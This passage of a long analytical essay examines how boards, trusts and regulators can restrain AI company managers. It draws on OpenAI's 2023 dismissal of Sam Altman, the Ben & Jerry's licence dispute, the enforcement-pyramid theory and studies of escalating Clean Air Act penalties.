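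Unlike a bluff, a threat that creates only a risk of disaster can fail once and remain believable. If a board says it will certainly dismiss the chief executive and then doesn't, managers learn that it was bluffing. But if it creates a real 5% risk of dismissal and nothing happens, they learn very little, because that was the likely outcome anyway. The risk also builds up, so a 1% chance of disaster each week becomes about 41% over a year.

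A board can't easily leave a dismissal to chance, since everyone would know that it could ignore the result. But it could start a process that it doesn't fully control, such as commissioning an outside investigation and promising to publish the findings, or taking its concerns to a regulator. Either step might lead to the chief executive's departure, or to nothing. The managers could reduce the risk by fixing the problem early.

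It would be a strange policy to adopt deliberately, though, because staff and customers are in the boat too.

A board that raised the risk of a crisis to pressure managers would endanger a company it has duties to, and the crisis might come after the managers had already given way. If the board can order a delay, that is usually better because, unlike a higher risk of a crisis, it gives testers time to look for faults.

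Some uncertainty exists without anyone creating it. Anthropic's trust can reportedly block important decisions, but outsiders don't know on what terms. The company's managers presumably do, so this secrecy probably doesn't restrain them much, though doubt about what the trustees would be willing to do might.

### Telling restraint from paralysis

Since a power can go unused whether or not it restrains anyone, an observer has to look for other signs. One is that managers change their proposals before the overseer reviews them, perhaps by adding tests or planning a smaller release. This is evidence of restraint only if they made the change because of the overseer, and engineers often improve plans for their own reasons. Someone with access to drafts and minutes could apply the method that Cameron and colleagues used for bills, noting the overseer's past objections and checking whether later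 proposals changed in line with them. Outsiders can't do this at an AI company, because they see the released model but not the plan that managers started with.

Managers may withdraw a request when they learn that the overseer will probably refuse it. Outsiders sometimes notice that an announced launch hasn't happened, but they usually can't tell whether the overseer objected or the model was disappointing. If the company never announced the launch, they may not notice anything. The delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested became public through court testimony.

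When an overseer knows about breaches and doesn't respond, that is a sign of paralysis. Managers have crossed a line and found that nothing happens, so it is hard to argue that they are carefully avoiding the overseer's anger. One small breach doesn't show much, and the overseer may have dealt with it privately, but a series of similar breaches would be more worrying.

Outsiders can probably learn the most by comparing an AI company's conduct with its published safety commitments. If the company releases a model without running a test it had promised, they can see the breach and any public response. But they may not know whether the overseer had heard about the breach or reprimanded anyone in private.

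The closest thing to an experiment is a change in the power itself. If managers take more risks after an overseer loses a power, the power was probably restraining them. If they carry on as before, it may have done little, although good habits formed under the power can persist without it. Every American president has had the veto, so Cameron suggests comparing states instead.

Outsiders can see some of these changes at AI companies, because share-sale filings and agreements with state authorities describe the overseers' formal powers, and model releases are public. But a company seldom changes only its oversight. A restructuring or share sale can also bring in new money and new investors, either of which could make managers bolder. With so few frontier AI companies to compare, it would be hard to tell which change affected managers' behavior.

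## Two cases in which a drastic power was used

Outsiders rarely learn what an overseer tried before it used a drastic power, or what it expected to happen. In two cases, lawsuits have put much of this on record. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and several of the people involved testified about it in the spring of 2026. The board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to end an Israeli licence against the wishes of the company's owner, Unilever, and the two sides went to court over the consequences.

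### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

On paper, OpenAI's board had almost complete power over the company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors. In 2019 it moved its business into a company that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's directors kept control. Their duty was to the mission of safe and beneficial AI, and investors could not vote them out. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that the company suggested investors view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft held 49% of the company but had no seat on the board.

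Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three members, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, came from outside the company.

The outside directors complained mainly about Altman's honesty. Daily Journal reports that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Toner testified that she was used to the board not knowing about things. McCauley testified that she had "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight, and that directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The Mendocino Voice also reports that Altman, under cross-examination, said he did not agree with the four witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, who had testified that he lied to them or misled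 them.

This testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder with a competing AI company. His lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest. A jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026, but his claims were about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the dismissal.

The directors had complained before they acted. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). Sutskever then spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the outside directors' request, he put it into a 52-page memo, in which he accused Altman of lying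 and of setting executives against one another. He didn't send the memo to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but said in a deposition that it had not been feasible. He was waiting for a board on which the majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which came about after a series of departures. For much of that time, then, he lacked the votes. A board with different members might have acted sooner, even though the consequences would have been the same, so the argument that overseers avoid drastic powers because of their consequences may not fully explain the delay.

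At noon on Friday, November 17, the directors other than Brockman told Altman by video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Their public statement said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft heard a few minutes beforehand. Brockman, who had also lost his board seat, resigned the same day.

Over the weekend, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital campaigned for Altman's return, and executives told the board that OpenAI would not survive without him. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but that the circumstances that weekend were not so extreme. The directors who had agreed to dismiss Altman therefore disagreed about how much harm to the company they would accept.

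On Sunday the board replaced its interim chief executive, the technology chief Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman, together with colleagues, would join it to lead a new research team. On Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

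On Wednesday, November 22, the company announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. (TIME's count of two resignations among three directors seems to leave out Sutskever, who had changed sides.)

The employees' threat was as drastic as the dismissal, since carrying it out would probably have ruined the company in which many of them held shares. It was credible because Microsoft had jobs ready for them, and it worked without being carried out. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding Altman's return and testified that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire the staff. Fried and Reiter cite press reports of considerable pressure behind the scenes. The job offer may have mattered more than anything Microsoft said to the directors.

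Altman has since said in court that the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure (California Insider). Any later chief executive of OpenAI will know this. Before November 2023 it was hard to say whether OpenAI's managers discounted the threat of dismissal, but they now have more reason to take it less seriously.

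### Whether better preparation would have changed the outcome

A committee of OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the previous board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in their relationship and a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The reviewers found that the board had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it to. They also found that it had acted quickly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

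Trust and safety are hard to separate completely. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. An overseer that can't believe what it hears about safety reviews has a safety problem even if the model is harmless. But Sutskever, whose memo covered this episode, said in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He had relied on what Murati told him.

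Murati also supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots. She testified that Altman had at times been deceptive, but that she wanted him to stay and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. The directors had chosen her to run the company without securing her support, even though Sutskever had discussed Altman's removal with her "for a long time", as Reuters reports. Sutskever also said he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. He thought the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

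So the directors had no settled successor, no detailed public explanation and no agreement with the company's main investor. They could have prepared all three, but each conversation this required would have made Altman more likely to hear of the plan.

OpenAI was unusual in that its value lay largely in employees who could all move to one waiting employer. Even a well-prepared board would have faced that danger, but might have given fewer employees a reason to leave.

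The dismissal therefore supports the premise that using drastic powers has severe consequences, though the severity depends partly on how the overseer uses them. It also shows that calling such powers "never used" is an overstatement.

### Smaller measures against a lack of candour

OpenAI's board had more options than dismissing Altman. Because it controlled the company, it could have ordered managers to give it written notice before every launch. It could have met senior staff regularly without Altman, or asked for the records of GPT-4 Turbo's safety review. It could also have hired a law firm before the dismissal, as its successors did afterwards. The board's main powers were therefore all-or-nothing more in practice than in law. It probably lacked its own staff, reliable information and, for most of the period, a majority willing to confront Altman.

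A notice rule would have dealt well with the complaint about ChatGPT. Launches are public, so the directors could have seen for themselves whether Altman was following the rule. If he had broken a clear written rule twice, they would also have had a reason to dismiss him that employees could understand.

It would have done much less about the accusation that Altman told different people different things in private. Directors who don't trust a chief executive can't take his or her word that a fault is fixed. The board would have needed to hear directly from other executives, who would have needed some protection if they spoke up. A financial penalty probably wouldn't have worked well either, since Altman had told the Senate that he held no equity in OpenAI, as The Mendocino Voice notes.

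David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. That seems right, but a board can refuse to tolerate something without dismissing someone over it. If dismissal is the only response the board considers, managers may become less candid, because a manager who expects to be dismissed over bad news has a reason to hide it.

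The crisis ended with two smaller measures. Altman came back without his board seat, which he regained in March 2024, and outside lawyers investigated. The old board could have imposed both instead of firing him. Altman might have resisted, or employees might have rebelled anyway, but fewer of them would probably have threatened to resign over an investigation than over the loss of their chief executive.

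### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to an unusual division of power, which Fried and Reiter describe in detail. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. But independent directors, who chose their own successors, held nine of the board's eleven seats. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

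For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. In 2008, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected because closing the plant would betray the social mission, and that Unilever then agreed to keep it open. If so, the board influenced an operational decision without a public fight, which counts against the premise that people under oversight discount drastic powers. But this account comes from the board's court complaint, and Unilever may have had other reasons to keep the plant.

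The dispute that became public concerned Avi Zinger, who had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. His territory included land beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there, and in October the company amended the licence to cover only "the State of Israel". Zinger kept selling in the settlements, apparently because Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers based on location.

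This board did try a smaller measure first, and it failed. That failure is some evidence against the premise that less drastic measures would be effective restraints, but it happened because Zinger could not lawfully comply. A stronger version of the same demand would have met the same obstacle. A different measure, such as donating the profits from those sales, might have avoided it.

On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022, but that it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board, as overseer, could stop the renewal, but the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, still controlled the website and had added the line about staying against the board's wishes. The board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

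The backlash fell mostly on Unilever. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and customers and politicians condemned it. Its market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, and Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 to $26 billion. These figures probably overstate the damage from the licence decision, because Unilever also published disappointing results that July and its later failed bid for the drugmaker GSK's consumer business worried investors.

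In June 2022, Unilever gave Zinger, previously a licensee, ownership of the rights he needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued, and the two sides settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million over two years for human rights and humanitarian groups, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grew them. The two sides soon disagreed over these promises too, and the board sued again in 2024.

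The independent directors kept their seats for more than four years after the announcement. At the end of 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

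This case fits the premise about cost poorly, because those who decided to use the power did not bear most of the immediate loss. An overseer in that position may act too readily. In the earlier worked example, a stop caused a total loss of 100. If an overseer had no other measure and noticed only a fifth of that loss, it would order a stop whenever the expected harm was above 20, so it might cause a loss of 100 to prevent an expected harm of 21. Smaller measures would help such an overseer only if it preferred them, and it would have less reason to.

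### Fried and Reiter's case for a way to remove the overseers

Fried and Reiter call people like these directors "self-appointed mission guardians". Critics usually worry that such guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all push for profit. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. Benefit to society is harder to measure than profit, so a company can't easily pay guardians for it. If investors can't remove them either, guardians have little besides their own judgment to restrain them.

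Fried and Reiter argue that the result can be "double trouble", in which the guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop the sales but left Zinger able to continue them permanently. OpenAI's directors, on their account, wanted a safer company, but Altman stayed while most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati later left to start their own companies. Fried and Reiter also argue that guardians at one or two AI companies do little good if competitors take up whatever those companies abandon.

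Fried and Reiter therefore favour a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of investors remove the guardians. Anthropic's trust has one. They argue that investors would be unlikely to use it when humanity was really at risk, and would also fear public criticism or government intervention. Guardians would know that they could go some way against investors' wishes, but not too far. Fried and Reiter admit that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little.

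The evidence for all this is thin. Fried and Reiter have found only three companies with guardians of this kind, and one of them, Anthropic, has had no public crisis. They set aside companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where a trust or foundation has lasting control, because those bodies depend on the company's profits and so have less reason to fight investors. That is a reasonable distinction, but it leaves two failures. Ben & Jerry's had gone about 21 years without an open conflict before the first of them. (Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

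It is also uncertain whether OpenAI's directors defeated their own mission. If their complaint was about candour, the right test is whether later boards received better information, and the departures of Sutskever and Murati are weak evidence on that question. Murati had wanted Altman to stay, and Sutskever said he left because he had a new vision that suited a new company. Some safety oversight remains, since OpenAI's nonprofit now has a committee that can delay releases. Nobody knows what the company would look like if the board had done nothing. The outcome at Ben & Jerry's was plainly closer to a defeat, although the directors won some money for causes they supported.

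A kill switch might not have prevented either crisis. In 2023 OpenAI's board lost within five days, mainly to employees who had no formal right to remove a director. Ben & Jerry's directors eventually lost their seats as well. Formal protection from investors was much weaker than it looked. A kill switch could still make guardians more cautious, and might allow a more orderly removal than a threat of mass resignation.

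That caution is useful if guardians are about to overreach, but harmful if they have seen a danger that investors have missed. Fried and Reiter offer the assurance that investors would hold back when humanity was at risk, but this would be true only if investors recognised the risk. Estimates of harm from a new AI model can differ enormously, and investors would hear the managers' estimate as well as the guardians'. Guardians are most valuable as overseers when they disagree with the managers and are right.

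The kill switch is itself a drastic power. Investors can use it to change or abolish the trust, but not to reverse a single decision about a model. Fried and Reiter expect it to work mostly by deterrence. If they are right, the trustees' unused power to replace directors might restrain Anthropic's managers in the same way.

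## The enforcement pyramid

A trust that can only replace directors has few options between giving advice and taking that drastic step. Some public regulators have had the same problem for decades. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed giving them a pyramid of sanctions, and later developed the idea with Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, calls the result "arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement" of recent years.

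### From persuasion to revocation

Suppose an inspector finds that a nursing home ties residents to their chairs to save on staff. In the example pyramid in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the inspector first tries to persuade the manager to stop. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter. The next steps are a civil penalty, a fine that doesn't require a criminal conviction, and then a criminal prosecution. If the home still ties people up, the agency suspends its licence, and as a last resort revokes it. The pyramid narrows toward the top because most cases should end at the bottom, and the agency should need each higher layer less often than the one below.

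The argument that overseers rarely use all-or-nothing powers comes mainly from one passage in the book, which also appears almost word for word in Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*. According to the passage, it is not unusual for an agency's only effective power to be suspending or withdrawing a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that it is "politically impossible and morally unacceptable" for all but the most extraordinary offences. So when the agency threatens to do this unless a station cooperates, the station has little reason to believe it.

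This is a second reason for holding back. In the worked example, the overseer didn't act because a stop would destroy more than it saved. Here the agency might be willing to act, but the public would not accept such a severe punishment for a modest offence. Ayres and Braithwaite support the claim mainly with parallels, such as juries that refuse to convict when the sentence seems excessive. They don't count how many agencies failed to act for this reason.

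They also point out that an agency may lack a sanction severe enough for the worst offences. Suppose there are five offences of rising seriousness, and the agency has only two sanctions, which suit the third and fourth. Both are too harsh for the two mildest offences and too lenient for the worst one. The agency needs at least three more sanctions, including one harsher than any it has. The theory therefore supports severe measures as well as mild ones.

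### Tit-for-tat enforcement

The rule for moving up and down the pyramid comes from game theory. In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz treated regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating in any one round, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The firm wants to spend as little as possible on regulation, and the regulator wants as much compliance as it can get. Scholz argued that the regulator's best strategy is often tit-for-tat, in which the regulator is lenient with the firm while the firm complies, punishes it as soon as it cheats, and forgives it once it complies again.

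An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose a firm gains 3 a year by complying and 5 by cheating when the regulator is lenient. While the regulator is punishing it, the firm gains nothing by complying and 1 by continuing to cheat. A firm that cheats this year and makes amends next year gets 5 and then 0, which is worse than 3 and 3. Continuing to cheat is no better, because it brings in 5 once and then 1 a year.

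A firm can still gain by cheating if it may never deal with the regulator again. With these numbers, it should comply only if it thinks the chance of another round is above two-thirds. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails against a profit-seeking firm that deals with the regulator only once.

Plain tit-for-tat has another weakness. Firms often negotiate over how and when to comply, and a firm that expects the same penalty however long it holds out has a reason to drag out the talks. Ayres and Braithwaite add more layers partly so that firms face a higher penalty the longer they delay.

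### Mixed motives and the least sanction that works

Scholz assumed that firms care only about money. Braithwaite reached the same strategy after years of fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, where he found that motives varied. Many managers did costly things because the law required them, or because an inspector had convinced them that residents would benefit. Others took whatever they could get away with. Often the same person had both motives. For example, the owners of two otherwise dismal nursing homes kept caring for residents who could no longer pay, even at a substantial loss.

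People will exploit an overseer that only persuades, but starting with punishment insults those who meant to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who has made an honest mistake. If the auditor treats him as a cheat, he stops thinking about what he owes and starts trying to win. They also cite Chester Bowles's estimate from his time at the agency that controlled American prices in the Second World War. He thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible.

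Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that a regulator should use the least severe sanction that is enough to secure compliance. Punishment is expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes everyone will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. People who behave well because of a conspicuous threat or reward are also less likely to continue after it is gone. A review that Ayres and Braithwaite quote counted more than 50 studies of this effect. Much of the research they rely on involved children and college students, who may be a poor guide to how company executives behave.

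This principle doesn't make small penalties good in themselves. Ayres and Braithwaite's example of a badly designed system is the American workplace safety agency of the time, whose inspectors constantly handed out "flea-bite fines" and had no serious sanction to escalate to. The two thought this approach destroyed cooperation without gaining any of the benefits of toughness. An overseer might get the same result if it sent an AI company's managers frequent minor reprimands and had no stronger sanction available.

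### Why the drastic sanction has to stay

In this theory, the power to revoke a licence is useful even if the agency rarely uses it. A firm that ignores a warning letter can expect a fine, and then a prosecution if it ignores the fine, so it has a reason to settle early. Ayres and Braithwaite predict that a more severe sanction at the tip of the pyramid will push more cases down to the base. If the state cuts off the tip, they write, there is "less prospect of self-regulation". An overseer that traded its one drastic power for several small ones would be doing the opposite of what they recommend.

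The tip of the pyramid is also needed for people who respond to nothing else. Regulators told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who let the state put them out of business rather than take instructions. Fines don't work on people like that, so the agency has to be able to stop them from operating.

A station that would ignore a threat to its licence when revocation is the only penalty would take the same threat seriously at the top of a pyramid, because milder penalties come first. An agency that has already warned, fined and prosecuted a firm can revoke its licence without seeming unreasonable, because the firm has had several chances to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite expect patient escalation to give the agency a reputation for fairness as well as toughness.

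If they are right, smaller measures could make a stop more likely in some serious cases by reducing opposition to it. In the worked example, smaller measures made a stop less likely, because an overseer that could order a fix needed a stop less often. Both effects could be real. The first would matter most when an overseer wants to stop something but lacks support, and the second when it would welcome an excuse not to.

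Ayres and Braithwaite propose another pyramid for whole industries. At its base, firms regulate themselves. In the second layer, firms write their own rules, and the state approves and enforces them. In the third, the state writes the rules and can choose whether to punish a breach. At the top, it must punish breaches. An industry association that fears the upper layers has a reason to make its members comply.

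An agency's influence over firms depends heavily on what they believe about it. Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors, whose prosecutions led to tiny fines, got results partly by hinting at terrible consequences. But Ayres and Braithwaite warn that an agency with an enormous power it rarely uses could lose in court, or have to back down politically, the first time it tries to use it. OpenAI's board, though not a regulator, had much the same experience in November 2023.

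### Ninety-six Australian agencies

Ayres and Braithwaite call an agency with great powers and a gentle manner a "benign big gun". The idea came from a study by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite, who statistically grouped 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law. One group had enormous powers. The Reserve Bank could take over banks and seize gold, the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke broadcasters' licences, and oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig at huge expense. The core agencies in this group never or hardly ever used these powers, and hardly ever prosecuted anyone. A lawyer for a consumer group described the Tribunal's approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

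Braithwaite admits that the data don't show how well the agencies achieved their goals. Broadcasters may have responded to the Tribunal's informal signs of disapproval because they feared for their licences, or the Tribunal may have relied on those signs because it couldn't do anything else. The study is therefore good evidence that some overseers leave drastic powers unused, but it doesn't show whether they do so by choice or because they are unable to use them.

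The Tribunal is hard to fit to the theory. Braithwaite uses taking a television station off the air as an example of a threat with little credibility, yet the Tribunal, which could do it, belongs to the group of agencies that inspired the benign big gun. In 1987 the Tribunal's chairman called it "a toothless tiger" because of gaps in its legislation, though it still had very large powers over other matters. The Reserve Bank fits the theory better because it could also make banks hold more of their deposits in reserve, a step between informal persuasion and a takeover.

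### Objections to the pyramid

Moving up the pyramid step by step takes time. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, object that an agency dealing with a potentially catastrophic risk may have to start near the top. A warning letter is little use if an AI model is about to do irreversible damage. A defender of the pyramid can reply that starting at the bottom is only a presumption, which the overseer can drop when the danger is great enough. That seems right, but it changes the theory a good deal, because the overseer now has to judge the danger before choosing a measure instead of waiting to see whether the company cooperates.

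The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whom Baldwin and Black cite, thinks it is also unfair to base a firm's treatment on how cooperative it is. A firm that does widespread harm can get mild treatment if it is helpful afterwards, while an uncooperative firm can get severe treatment for something minor. An AI company may answer every question promptly and still have built a dangerous model.

Braithwaite later revised the rule so that the regulator would still begin by negotiating, but its next step would depend on the kind of firm. It would keep talking to well-meaning firms, deter calculating ones, and take away the licences of incompetent or irrational ones. This helps only if the regulator can tell these kinds of firm apart. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, one nursing home administrator was by turns caring, dictatorial and coolly economic.

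Overseers may not move up the pyramid even when they should. Baldwin and Black mention shortages of staff and evidence, and fear of how politicians or businesses will react. In English fisheries enforcement, for example, inspectors sometimes sent a written warning only if their evidence was also likely to stand up in court. Milder measures should let an overseer act on weaker evidence, but an overseer loses this advantage if it demands the same proof for a warning as for a prosecution. Whether overseers would use milder measures therefore depends on their habits and rules as well as on the measures themselves.

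Returning to milder measures can be hard too, because a firm may not trust an agency that has just prosecuted it. If several regulators share a job, firms may not know which one to listen to. When Baldwin and Black studied British environmental enforcement in 2005, central government, local authorities and the police all dealt with the illegal dumping of waste. A leading AI company may hear from its board, a trust, a safety committee and authorities on two continents, so it could easily overlook a mild warning from one of them.

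A warning also carries little moral weight with people who think the rule is pointless. Gezelius argues that tit-for-tat is most likely to succeed where the law matches the moral views of the people it governs. Where it doesn't match them, regulators face what the legal scholar Christine Parker calls a "compliance trap". Businesses and politicians may turn against regulators who treat an offence as serious wrongdoing, but if regulators play it down to avoid a fight, firms learn that it isn't serious.

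The pyramid's popularity is not good evidence that it works. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that practitioners liked it partly because it justified the professional autonomy they wanted, even though gradual escalation proved hard to carry out. Ivec and Valerie Braithwaite (2015), in *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, list dozens of bodies that have drawn on the theory, from food inspectors to tax offices. They did not evaluate the results, and they say it is hard to know whether each body applied the principles or merely endorsed them.

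John Braithwaite has since given up part of the claim about the tip, that a more severe last resort always helps. If it did, a protest movement should gain from having an armed wing in reserve, but Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues found that a violent fringe made nonviolent campaigns less effective. They also found that nonviolent campaigns against governments were twice as likely to succeed as armed ones. Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, accepts that this refutes the benign big gun as a general theory. Dismissing a chief executive isn't violence, so the findings may not apply to companies. But an overseer can still lose allies by taking a drastic measure, as OpenAI's board did among the company's staff when it dismissed Altman.

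### Escalating fines for American air polluters

The most detailed estimates of what escalation achieves come from enforcement of the US Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts classify a plant as compliant, an ordinary violator or a "high priority violator". High priority violators face more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. In 2011 a Texas oil refinery became a priority violator after someone caused a leak by closing a valve that should have been open. The next year it had another small release, similar to earlier ones, and was fined twice as much. It left the category in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

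Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, had records of inspections, violations, fines and investments for virtually all plants in highly polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. This gave them 2.3 million observations, each covering one plant for one quarter. In their model, a plant weighs the cost of cleaner equipment against the fines and inspections it can expect without it. They estimated these costs from the decisions of real plants, and then simulated what the plants would do under other rules. The figures are averages per plant per quarter:

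| Rule | Fines | Pollution damage | Share of plants that are priority violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalating fines | $320 | $1.53 million | 1.4% |
| Flat fines, same total | $320 | $4.04 million | 30.8% |
| Flat fines, same damage | $1,980 | $1.53 million | 2.8% |
| Fines for priority violators doubled | $360 | $1.48 million | 1.0% |

Under flat fines, ordinary and priority violators in the same industry and region, with similar potential for harm, would pay the same. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To prevent that rise, the EPA would have to increase fines by 519%. Escalation works in the model because a plant with a first small violation gets a chance to fix it cheaply, while a priority violator has a strong reason to invest in getting out of that status. The 164% is a rough estimate, since damage under flat fines could plausibly be between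 about $1.7 million and $6.4 million.

This is good evidence for making penalties depend on a firm's record, but it doesn't test the whole pyramid. Blundell and colleagues compared escalating fines with flat fines, not a range of sanctions with a single drastic one, and they didn't study persuasion. Their flat-fine simulations removed the direct burden of being a priority violator, such as closer oversight, so the fines may not explain the whole difference. They also lacked detailed pollution data for most observations and couldn't simulate changes in inspection policy. Studying regulators that started with only a drastic sanction and later gained smaller ones would be a closer test.

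Doubling the fines for priority violators would reduce pollution damage by only 3.3%. This seems to be evidence against the idea that harsher penalties at the top of the pyramid make a large difference, though even a doubled fine is far milder than closing a plant.

Evidence from Florida suggests a larger effect. In 2012 the EPA reviewed the state's environmental regulator and found its penalties for priority violators inadequate. Florida then raised those penalties substantially and changed little for other plants. In *When Threats Become Credible*, Blundell (2019) compared Florida's plants with others in nearby states and found that emissions fell by roughly 31% across all Florida plants. Emissions also fell at plants that were not priority violators, which Ayres and Braithwaite would expect if the treatment of the worst offenders influences everyone else. Florida's penalties had been low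 enough for the EPA to object, so raising penalties may achieve less where the threat is already believable.

Regulators can escalate inspections as well as penalties. Texas inspects plants more often if they have bad records under its water pollution and hazardous waste rules, or if their owners have bad records at other plants. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, used data on 7,379 plants to simulate raising the chance of an inspection by 10 percentage points. Among owners of several plants, aiming the extra inspections at plants with bad records left the social cost of pollution, as the regulator weighs it, 55% lower than spreading them evenly. Aiming them at owners with bad records left it 76% lower. Most of this benefit came from owners taking more care at all their plants, because a violation at one brought inspectors to the others. An AI company's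 overseer could similarly examine the company's next model more closely after a breach involving the last one.

### One company instead of thousands

A regulator with thousands of plants can punish one severely to deter the others. Ayres and Braithwaite expect news of a single severe case to spread through an industry. A board or trust usually oversees one company, so if its most severe measure ruins that company, it has no others to deter. Such an overseer also has less chance to find out what works. Blundell and colleagues found that plants differed widely in which measures burdened them, and some even seemed to benefit from inspections. An average over thousands of plants is little help in predicting how one unusual company would respond.

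A board is better placed than a regulator in one respect, because it deals with the same managers many times a year. Tit-for-tat requires that the two sides will probably deal with each other again, and here they usually will, unless a release is so dangerous, or a quarrel so bitter, that there may not be another chance.

A board can also find allies inside the company. Inspectors in Braithwaite's studies often got quiet help from mine safety directors and directors of nursing, who told them that head office had refused to pay for a repair but would find the money if the inspector insisted. A safety team at an AI company may be in a similar position, and an order from the board could help it get the time or computing power it needs.

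The middle of the pyramid is harder for a board to copy, because a board gains little by fining its own company and can't prosecute anyone. It needs other intermediate measures, such as delays, conditions or public reports.

A regulator can usually go to court if a company refuses to pay a fine, but if managers ignore a trust's advice, the trustees may have no court to turn to, only their power over directors. Even an overseer with a milder measure may need a stronger one in reserve. On Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requests should work better if managers also fear something worse, and the failed dismissal in 2023 probably reduced that fear.

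An overseer with no severe sanction of its own might be able to rely on another body's. Neil Gunningham, Peter Grabosky and Darren Sinclair proposed a pyramid with three sides, one for the state, one for bodies such as trade associations and professions, and one for companies themselves. An overseer that runs out of measures on one side can turn to another. For example, trustees who could not get managers to run a safety test might take the matter to a regulator with the power to demand information or restrict the model. The trustees would need the right to pass on what they knew, and the regulator would have to be willing to act. If both conditions were met, managers would have a reason to listen to the trustees before anyone had to replace a director.

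## Regulators that had one drastic sanction and were given smaller ones

Overseers that had one drastic sanction for years and then gained smaller ones provide a closer test than the air-pollution studies. Three examples are the agency that runs Medicare, the American health programme for elderly and disabled people; the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects American taxes; and the European Union. An overseer can use new measures constantly without improving anyone's conduct, so use and improvement need separate evidence.

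### American nursing homes

Medicare and Medicaid (a programme for people on low incomes) pay for much of the care in American nursing homes. To receive this money, a home must meet federal standards, which state inspectors check about once a year. In the early 1980s the federal government's only real penalty for a home that failed to meet them was to end its contract, which usually put the home out of business.

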